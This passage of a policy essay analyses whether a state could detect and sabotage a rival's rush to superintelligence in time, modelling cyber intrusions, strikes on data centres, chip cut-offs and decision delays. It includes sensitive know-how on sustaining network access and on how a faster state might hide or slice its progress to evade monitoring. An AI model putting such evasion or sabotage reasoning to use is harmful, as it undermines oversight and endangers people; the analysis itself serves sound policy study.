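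This doesn't require a precise public red line, since a government could keep its public warnings vague while its officials worked from an exact list. The list would still go out of date as AI changed, and a rival that stole it would know how much it could do without provoking sabotage.

Advance authorisation would save more time but carry greater risk. If each three-week step on the ladder includes a week of deliberation, approving all three beforehand would cut the total from nine weeks to six. Experience with NSPM-13 suggests that delegation can make cyber operations far more common, and a president could also delegate some early, reversible sabotage. Few leaders would hand over the decision to bomb a rival's data centres, and a commitment to attack automatically would be dangerous if the government's intelligence were wrong. A more realistic arrangement would let the secretary of defense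 order the first step while the president decides on the second.

Rehearsing the decision is easier and less provocative than delegating it, at least if governments rehearse quietly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants face an AI crisis and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Such an exercise could reveal that two departments each believe the other has to approve an attack, or that nobody has cleared the right lawyer to read the plans. It can't show leaders whether a real warning is true. The benefit also fades as officials leave, so a government would have to repeat the exercise for each new team.

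A line of communication with the rival could speed up the decision to act or delay it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. After a second summit in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. By early October, the two governments had not announced any shared red lines or rules on sabotage.

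If the slower state used the channel to ask about a suspicious change at a data centre, an honest answer could end a false alarm in a day, but a dishonest one could delay the decision by weeks, because leaders who fear war will want to believe it. Asking would also reveal what the slower state had noticed. Kennedy avoided revealing this when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October 1962. He didn't mention the photographs, because he had not yet settled on a response. A slower state that did ask could limit the delay by deciding beforehand how long to wait, perhaps 48 hours, and what proof to accept. The channel would save more time if the two sides used it, before any dash began, to agree on which activities would count as one, because the slower state's leaders would then have less to argue about.

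## Estimating how long sabotage takes and how much delay it buys

Once leaders give the order, their agencies need time to finish preparing the operation (P) and to carry it out until it interrupts the dash (E). These times vary widely between methods. Bombers can reach another continent within a day, whereas the best-documented cyberattacks on physical equipment took one and a half to five years to develop. Methods also differ in how long the victim needs to recover. The timing condition doesn't include recovery time, but an interruption achieves little if the project restarts a week later.

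### Cyber operations

Much of the public evidence on cyber sabotage comes from Ukraine. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer studied five operations by hackers he links to the Russian state, and timed each from the start of development to the end of the operation.

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disruption lasted up to 20 hours and didn't affect the vote |
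| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, with collateral damage |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small, contained disruption |

The hackers behind the 2015 attack began trying to enter the power companies' office networks in May 2014. They took about five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment, then another fourteen months to work out how to operate them. When they cut the power, the companies' staff switched to manual control and restored it within six hours. The companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it, so Maschmeyer thinks the hackers owed their access mainly to luck.

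The same group took another year to prepare the 2016 attack. The attack could in theory have caused lasting damage, but the hackers made a mistake that prevented it. The power company also recovered much faster because of what it had learned from the earlier blackout.

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, took five years to develop. But MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. It also spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010.

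Maschmeyer explains such results by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where control includes avoiding early discovery and unintended effects. Attackers can maximise at most two of the three, because they have to learn how someone else's system works without alerting its owner. They make mistakes if they hurry, and taking every precaution makes them very slow. Doing more damage requires access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which makes discovery more likely. The attack on the election commission was fast and ambitious, but the hackers overlooked the commission's backups. NotPetya was fast and did the most damage, but its makers lost control of the consequences.

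In a 2022 Lawfare article, Maschmeyer concluded that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Stopping a dash would be both important and urgent for a slower state.

The times in the table aren't the shortest possible. The hackers may have had no deadline, and the record leaves out any operation that nobody noticed. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the way US Cyber Command is organised, rather than the technology, makes it take weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. But Ukraine was an unusually easy target for Russia, which had spies in Ukrainian institutions and had supplied technology to many of the country's industrial plants.

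Hendrycks and Khoja consider security lax at most AI companies. Lax security makes espionage easier, but an attacker who can read a company's research files can't necessarily shut down its data centres.

An overt cyberattack needs much the same preparation as a covert one, because the attackers still have to get in unnoticed. It can be faster to carry out, since they can do all the damage at once instead of disguising it as a series of faults. This could cut E from weeks or months to hours. But the victim would know immediately that it was under attack and could start recovering.

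### Physical strikes

The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 were quick to carry out but took much longer to prepare. Seven B-2 bombers flew about 18 hours from Missouri, and the attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan took about 25 minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the operation had required months of planning and positioning. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an officer at a Pentagon agency had been studying Fordow since 2009, when the United States had no weapon that could destroy it.

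The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated early on, with low confidence, that the strikes caused a delay of a few months, but in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years.

A data centre is an easier target than an enrichment plant inside a mountain, so an attacker wouldn't need a special bomb or fifteen years of study. But before the B-2s arrived, Israel had bombed Iran for nine days and badly weakened its air defences. A slower state would have to get through intact American or Chinese defences.

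The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly and damaged a third in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region can survive losing one. The attack on 1 March took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

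The outage lasted much longer than the attack. Later in March, the conflict disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*. In April, the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. At the end of that month, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*.

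On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Some services had by then been down for more than six months. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work on the other two UAE zones was continuing and that AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

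The drones may have destroyed few computers. Centrum.cz's Czech account, *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, cites an internal Amazon document that listed 14 server racks out of service and five more affected in a Dubai building that took a direct hit. But the attack also damaged the building, its cooling failed, and water from the fire-suppression system got in. Further attacks then interrupted repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made replacement parts slower and more expensive to deliver.

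Six months would be long enough to ruin many dashes, but a regional cloud outage is weak evidence of how long sabotage would delay a large AI project. AWS could advise its customers to move elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region went down. The ride-hailing company Careem moved overnight and reported full service the next day. A government could also move its most important work to other data centres during a dash, and push out their commercial users. It would have more reason than Amazon to repair the damaged sites whatever the expense, and if there were only one strike, no further attacks would interrupt the repairs.

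Other differences suggest an AI project could be disrupted more. A large training run may need tens of thousands of linked chips, which are much harder to find elsewhere than server capacity for a ride-hailing app. If the strike destroyed the chips, replacing them might take longer than repairing the building. The Gulf outage shows how long an attacked data centre can stay out of use, but not how much research a well-funded government would lose.

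### Supply cut-offs

Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years". A government that controls part of the supply chain could ban exports the day it decides to, though a blockade would take longer to organise. Chips the faster state already owns would keep working.

A chip cut-off matters more the longer the dash lasts. Suppose the faster state's stock of chips would otherwise double every seven months, as the world's stock has been doing. After a complete cut-off at the start of the dash, it would have 11% fewer chips at five weeks than it would have had otherwise, 26% fewer at three months, and 70% fewer at a year. In a short dash, it might lose even less if it had spare chips in storage. A cut-off would therefore do more harm after a physical strike, when the faster state needed replacements, than it would alone.

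The next table compares the four methods. The ranges are judgements based on the cases above. The ranges in the last column are the least certain, because no attack is publicly known to have stopped a large AI project.

| Method | P from scratch | P with advance preparation | E | Likely delay to a large AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyber operation | 3 months to 5 years | Hours to weeks | Days to months | Days to weeks |
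| Overt cyberattack | 3 months to 5 years | Hours to weeks | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| Physical strikes | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Less than a day | Weeks to months |
| Supply cut-off | Days to months | Hours to days | Weeks to months before it hurts | Little at first, then growing |

### Preparing before the dash

The slower state can do most of this work before it detects anything. If its agencies have already chosen targets, built the tools and gained access, then when the order comes they only need to update the plan and check that it still works. This removes most of P from the sum, and for cyber operations it may save years.

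Preparations for physical attacks stay useful for longer than preparations for cyberattacks. A missile still works after the rival learns it exists, although planners have to update the target list as new data centres open. Secret access to a network usually ends when the victim finds it. As Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare, the victim can then cancel the stolen credentials, repair the weakness and remove the malware. An ordinary software update or new machines could also end the access by accident.

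A simple formula gives the share of the time in which the slower state would have access:

share = months access lasts / (months access lasts + months needed to regain it).

If the slower state's access to the project lasts a year on average and takes six months to regain, it has access two-thirds of the time. With two independent routes into the project, it would have at least one open 89% of the time, and with three, 96%.

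These figures are too optimistic for a dash. The faster state would probably tighten security just before the dash or as soon as it began, and might close every route at once, in which case having three routes would be little better than having one. The slower state can test its access regularly and keep looking for new routes, but this takes skilled people away from other work, and every new intrusion gives the faster state another chance to notice. A state that relies on cyber sabotage alone should therefore plan for the possibility that P will suddenly return to months.

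### Whether AI shortens the preparation

AI systems can now complete simulated attacks that take many steps to reach a target deep inside a network. This suggests they could shorten the slowest part of a real operation, which in the 2015 Ukraine attack was learning how the equipment worked. If AI had made that part ten times faster, it would have taken about six weeks instead of fourteen months, and the whole operation would have taken a little over six months instead of nineteen. If AI had also made gaining access ten times faster, the whole operation would have taken about eight weeks.

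A simulation leaves out much of what makes real sabotage slow. An attacker can't simply start again after failing in a real network, because the failure may alert the victim and lose the attacker access that took months to gain. Real data centres also contain equipment the attacker may never have seen, and planners would still struggle to predict an attack's effects. AI won't shorten the delays at Cyber Command much either, if War on the Rocks is right that its organisation causes them.

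Defenders can use the same systems to look for weaknesses in their own networks. They have the advantage that they can see all their own software and test it openly. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed. Defenders also have to repair what they find without breaking anything, and they may be slow to change the equipment that runs a data centre's power and cooling.

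Suppose AI helps both sides, cutting the average life of an intrusion from twelve months to three and the time needed to regain access from six months to six weeks. Under the formula for access, the slower state still has access two-thirds of the time, but it regains lost access much sooner. If AI helps the slower state only half as much, so that it needs three months to get back in, it has access just half the time.

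The second case may be closer to a dash, because the faster state by definition has the better AI. But it would have to use some of that AI for security instead of research, and it might not want to. For now, AI could plausibly cut the time needed to prepare a new cyber operation from years to months. There is much less reason to expect it to cut that time to weeks when the defender is alert and has better systems.

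### What a timely strike achieves

A strike that lands before the point of no return may still only postpone the breakout. In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis argues that sabotage delays an AI project but can't stop it from succeeding. Developers monitor a model closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended and could go back to the last good version. An attack meant to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and the operators could limit the damage by turning off the power. Reaching every important site with missiles and drones would also be difficult.

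Abecassis's evidence comes partly from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either. He writes that he has yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in such a game, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited. The results also depend on how much damage the organisers and players assume an attack would do, so they can't confirm that assumption.

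North Korea's missile programme offers some real-world evidence. The Cato Institute describes American cyber operations against the systems that guide North Korea's missiles and track them during tests. The operations failed to halt the programme, but they demonstrated American capabilities without causing escalation. However, North Korea had years to recover from each setback, while an AI project racing to beat a rival might have only weeks.

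Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states have a more stable, verifiable arrangement. This defends delay as a policy, but a delay of a few weeks would be much shorter than the years they want, so the slower state would have to strike again.

Suppose each strike sets the project back R weeks and the slower state can land one every K weeks. The state can prevent the breakout only if R is at least K and the first strike lands in time. If R is less than K, the project makes a net K − R weeks of progress between strikes, so the attacks only delay the breakout.

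Suppose a project would reach the point of no return in week 25 without sabotage, but strikes begin in week 14 and recur every eight weeks. When the first strike hits, the project still needs eleven weeks of undisturbed work.

| Weeks lost to each strike (R) | Strikes landed | Week in which the project reaches the point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 37 |
| 6 | 6 | 61 |
| 8 or more | As many as it takes | Never, while the strikes continue |

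If each strike sets the breakout back six weeks, the strikes delay it by 36 weeks in total but don't stop it. If the first strike lands after week 25, the strikes don't help, however much damage each could have done earlier.

K is longer than a missile's flight time because the slower state has to find out whether the last strike worked, decide on another and prepare it. K therefore repeats most of the original response time. The two attacks on Ukraine's grid came about a year apart and the longer blackout lasted only six hours, so R was far below K. The physical attacks on AWS came within weeks of one another and caused outages lasting months, so R was well above K for the sites that Iran hit. But Iran was attacking during an open war, and a slower state that bombed its rival's data centres every few weeks would also be at war.

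For an AI project, R depends on the share of its computing power that the attack disables as well as on how long repairs take. If progress is roughly proportional to computing power, then

weeks lost = share disabled × weeks until repaired.

Disabling 40% of the project's chips for 20 weeks delays it by eight weeks, just enough to hold it off in the example. Disabling 11%, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet probably affected, for the same period delays it by only about two weeks. The delay is shorter if the faster state can replace the missing chips from commercial data centres or drop its least useful experiments first. It is longer if a training run needs all the linked chips at the damaged site.

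R is also likely to fall with each strike. Ukraine recovered from the second blackout faster than from the first, and the Gulf states are considering how to make their data centres harder to destroy. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the UAE may disperse a major AI project and put some of it underground or in blast-resistant buildings. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) says the project is a planned five-gigawatt campus, and that work on more than $100 billion of AI construction across the Gulf has generally continued despite the attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that such protection takes time and money, so a faster state that starts only after the first strike may not finish before the next. It could avoid that problem by building the protection before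 the dash, though its preparations might warn the slower state.

Sabotage that only delays a breakout can still help the slower state if it can use the extra time. Suppose it is three months behind and a strike delays the faster state by four. If the slower state's project continues undisturbed, it is now a month ahead, and its rival has a reason to sabotage it in turn. A state that starts two years behind would still be 20 months behind after the same strike. It could use the four months to negotiate or to prepare a larger attack, but the faster state could use them to protect its data centres.

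## Comparing the times in worked cases

We can now add up the estimates for each of three slower states. The unprepared state relies on its spies and starts planning the sabotage only when its leaders order it. The prepared state has the same spies but built its means of attack before the dash. The inspecting state is also prepared, has monitors inside the faster state's data centres, and has leaders who authorised the first attack in advance. All times below are in weeks.

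| Slower state | D | A | P | E | L | 52-week window | 13-week window | 3-week window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 25 | 27 to spare | 12 late | 22 late |
| Prepared | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 39 to spare | just too late | 10 late |
| Inspecting | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 48.5 to spare | 9.5 to spare | 0.5 late |

All three states can stop a dash if they have a year. Only the inspecting state can do it in three months, and none can do it in three weeks.

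The nine weeks for detection are the time it takes to get three independent reports, and three weeks for the decision is quick for a government that starts debating only when the evidence arrives. Twelve weeks of preparation suits a missile strike or an unusually quick cyber operation. If the unprepared state needed 19 months, as the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 did, its response would take more than 90 weeks and be too late even for a one-year window. The inspecting state doesn't exist yet, because its two-week detection lag assumes monitoring equipment that nobody has finished developing and a rival that agrees to install it.

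Preparation matters most for the unprepared state because it takes nearly half of the 25 weeks. If the agencies start work after the first report, in week 3, they finish in week 15, three weeks after the order, and the whole response takes 16 weeks. That is much shorter than 25 weeks but still too long for a three-month window.

Detection matters most for the prepared state because it takes nine of the 13 weeks. Even if the decision and the attack were instant, the state would save only four weeks. A three-month window is also about 13 weeks, so any saving would put the response in time, but only by the amount saved.

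If the window is three weeks, the inspecting state finishes half a week too late. Detection is still its largest delay, and finding the dash four days sooner would let it finish in time. It could instead attack with missiles, which take less than a day rather than a week, and finish two or three days before the window closes. A very short window therefore gives the slower state a reason to choose the attack most likely to start a war.

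### Adding uncertainty

A margin of a week or two means little when nobody knows any of these times to within a week. Suppose the response time and the usable window are both lognormally distributed, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each is then as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. Suppose also that the median response takes 13 weeks, as for the prepared state, and the median window lasts 26 weeks. If each has a log standard deviation of 0.6, there is about a two-thirds chance that the response takes between 7 and 24 weeks, and the same chance that the window lasts between 14 and 47 weeks.

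The response is in time if ln N − ln L is above zero. If L and N are independent, this difference also follows a bell curve, with a mean of ln 26 − ln 13 ≈ 0.69 and a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. Then

Pr(L < N) = Φ(0.69 / 0.85) ≈ 0.79,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

If the median window is twice as long as the median response, the response has only a 79% chance of being in time. A 90% chance requires a mean difference of 1.28 standard deviations, which means a median window e^(1.28 × 0.85), or about three, times as long as the median response. A 95% chance requires a median window about four times as long.

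The next table gives the chance that sabotage would come in time in each of the earlier cases, assuming the values for those cases are medians with the same spread.

| Slower state | 52-week window | 13-week window | 3-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 81% | 22% | under 1% |
| Prepared | 95% | 50% | 4% |
| Inspecting | over 99% | 94% | 43% |

Delaney thinks a rise to superintelligence lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. The table supports him at the upper end of that range. If the rise takes three months, a state without inspections has at best an even chance of noticing and responding in time.

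A log standard deviation of 0.6 is probably too small for the window, because estimates of a breakout's length run from weeks to years. Raising it to 1 for the window alone lowers the 79% chance to 72%, and a 90% chance then requires a median window about four and a half times the median response. More uncertainty improves the odds for a state that would otherwise be late. The prepared state's chance in a three-week window rises from 4% to about 10%, because the window might turn out to be much longer than expected.

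### Strikes that fail or never come

A response that would fit the window still does nothing if the leaders never order it or the attack fails. If each of these goes right 90% of the time, the chance of stopping the dash in the 26-week example is

0.79 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64.

A faster state that would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from sabotage goes ahead unless it sees at least a 90% chance of being stopped. The slower state couldn't reach 90% by improving its timing alone, since even perfect timing would give only an 81% chance. A 64% chance deters a faster state only if its loss from sabotage would be more than about 56% of its gain from success.

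The 90% chance of a successful attack may be too high. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The slower state might not have to hit that many, because a dash lasting a few months would depend heavily on the largest data centres. But that state would have to know which ones mattered.

Delaney estimates a 42% chance that China launches attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying this by 79% would count some failures twice, because his figure already excludes attacks that achieve little. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying his two estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. He thinks an American government would have democratic reasons to back down, since voters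 care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But hawks might prevail by presenting a settlement as weakness.

Deterrence also depends on what the faster state knows about the slower state's preparations, so secret preparations may help to stop a dash without helping to deter one. If the faster state wrongly believes the slower state is unprepared, it expects a response to take 25 weeks and puts the chance of that response coming in time at only 52%, when the true chance is 79%. The slower state can display its missiles, but if it reveals that it has broken into the faster state's networks, it will soon lose that access.

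### How the estimate goes wrong

The count should start when the dash begins, not when the slower state detects it. The prepared state needs four weeks after detection, but nine weeks of the 13-week window have already passed by then. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a recursion would leave rivals enough time, since a recursion of three or four months could be mostly over before anyone noticed. Counting to the end of the breakout also overstates the time available if the faster state can hide copies of its model several weeks earlier.

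Setting P to zero can also be misleading, because it assumes that a state prepares once and stays prepared without further effort. If the prepared state's access to a network follows the earlier example, lasting a year on average and taking six months to regain, the state has no access a third of the time. If a dash begins during one of those gaps, the response takes 39 weeks and has only a 32% chance of being in time for a 26-week median window. Averaged over periods with and without access, the chance is 63%, compared with 79% if access were permanent.

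Barnett and Scher warn that governments are slow and might not develop the necessary methods of sabotage quickly enough. They also point out that AI companies' security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. A company that improved its security for ordinary commercial reasons could shut out the slower state without intending a dash.

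The calculation also assumes that L and N are independent, but a fast dash may be harder to see, as Arnold suggests in his AI Frontiers essay. If shorter windows tend to come with longer responses, so that their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the difference between those logarithms rises from 0.85 to 1.04. The chance of being in time then falls from 79% to 75%, and a 90% chance requires a median window 3.8 times the median response.

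The correlation could also be positive. An abrupt change is easier to notice than a gradual one, and leaders who know they have little time may decide faster. With a correlation of +0.5, the chance rises to 88%. But leaders can hurry only once they have the evidence, and the prepared state spends more than two-thirds of its response time gathering it. A negative correlation therefore seems more likely unless the slower state has inspectors.

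All these figures are calculated as if the dash started at a random time, but the faster state chooses when to start. It might wait until it has arrested an informant or removed intruders from its networks, or until an election or a war elsewhere distracts its rival's leaders. If it starts while the prepared state has no access, the chance of a timely response is 32%, rather than the average of 63%. But its choice is limited, because it can't be sure it has found every intrusion, and it may lose some of its lead each month it waits.

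The state attempting the breakout can also use salami slicing, advancing in small steps to get more done before its rival decides that it has crossed the red line. If this cut the median window from 26 weeks to 13, the prepared state's chance would fall from 79% to 50%. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would also make it hard to judge how advanced its AI was, which would lengthen D. A slower state should therefore test its plans against the moment and method that would suit its rival best.

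### The price of a fast response

The easiest way to respond faster is to require less evidence. If the prepared state's leaders consider acting after one report instead of three, detection takes three weeks and the whole response takes seven. The chance that the response is in time for a 13-week window rises from 50% to 77%.

The extra speed causes more false alarms. Suppose a harmless project looks suspicious four times a year, and each time there is a 10% chance of a false report. Over five years, leaders who act on a single report have an 88% chance of attacking a harmless project at least once. If they wait for three independent reports in a row, the chance is 2%.

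Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM would push both sides towards the first kind of policy, an argument Mazarr repeats in his later essay. Because it would be so hard to tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. "The result could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," they wrote. A government might then start a war on ambiguous evidence for fear that better evidence would arrive too late.

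Arnold explains how such fears could escalate. A state close to superintelligence expects an attack, so it considers attacking first. Its rival can foresee this and so has a reason to attack even sooner. Preparations for a quick response could make the problem worse, because the faster state can't tell whether missiles aimed at its data centres are there to stop a dash or to begin a surprise attack.

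Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a similar danger in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state that believed its rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear forces could face overwhelming pressure to strike first on incomplete information. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out how to deter and communicate with each other, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems attack and retaliate before people can intervene. A slower state would run that risk if it automated its decision to save a few days.

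In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's AI is more dangerous than the AI itself. She concludes that a rapid transition could be safer than a slow one because it would shorten the uncertain period. But she assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, computing power in use and similar signs. A secret dash would have the opposite effect because it would give the slower state less time and no better information.

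Hendrycks and Khoja give the RAND group the same reply they give Arnold, that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. Even without MAIM, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja want escalation ladders, agreed red lines and verification to replace "unstructured preemption" with something more predictable.

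Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race as a contest between the United States and China, and the results give both sides some support. In the simplest version, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the race itself creates the conflict. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable, as the RAND critics would expect. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that both countries share, such as losing control of the AI.

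Even if the race is to blame, a ladder can calm it only if there is time to go through its steps. The three-step ladder described earlier takes six weeks when leaders have approved all of it in advance. The inspecting state could start it two and a half weeks into the dash and finish at eight and a half weeks, well before the 13-week window closes. The prepared state wouldn't give its first order until week 12. With only a week left, it would have to start with its strongest attack or accept that it was probably too late.

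Verification is therefore the more important part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. Inspections shorten D by providing better evidence, so they can save time and reduce false alarms. A state that responds quickly because it has inspectors is much less dangerous than one that does so because its leaders will act on a rumour. But if the faster state refuses inspections, the slower state may see no way to respond in time except by lowering its standard of proof.

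Better protection of AI projects could also make a crisis more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if these projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. The slower state would then have no milder option to try first, and a false alarm would be far more likely to end in war.

Leaders would be under less pressure to act quickly if losing the race were less disastrous. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States make its society and its AI infrastructure harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Such measures would make a missed dash less harmful,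 so leaders could wait for more evidence before acting.

Some of the same measures would make a dash harder to stop. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike. If the faster state did this, D would grow and N might shrink, and its rival would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting itself or preparing for a dash. A promise not to attack wouldn't remove that suspicion because, as Mazarr acknowledges, the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.
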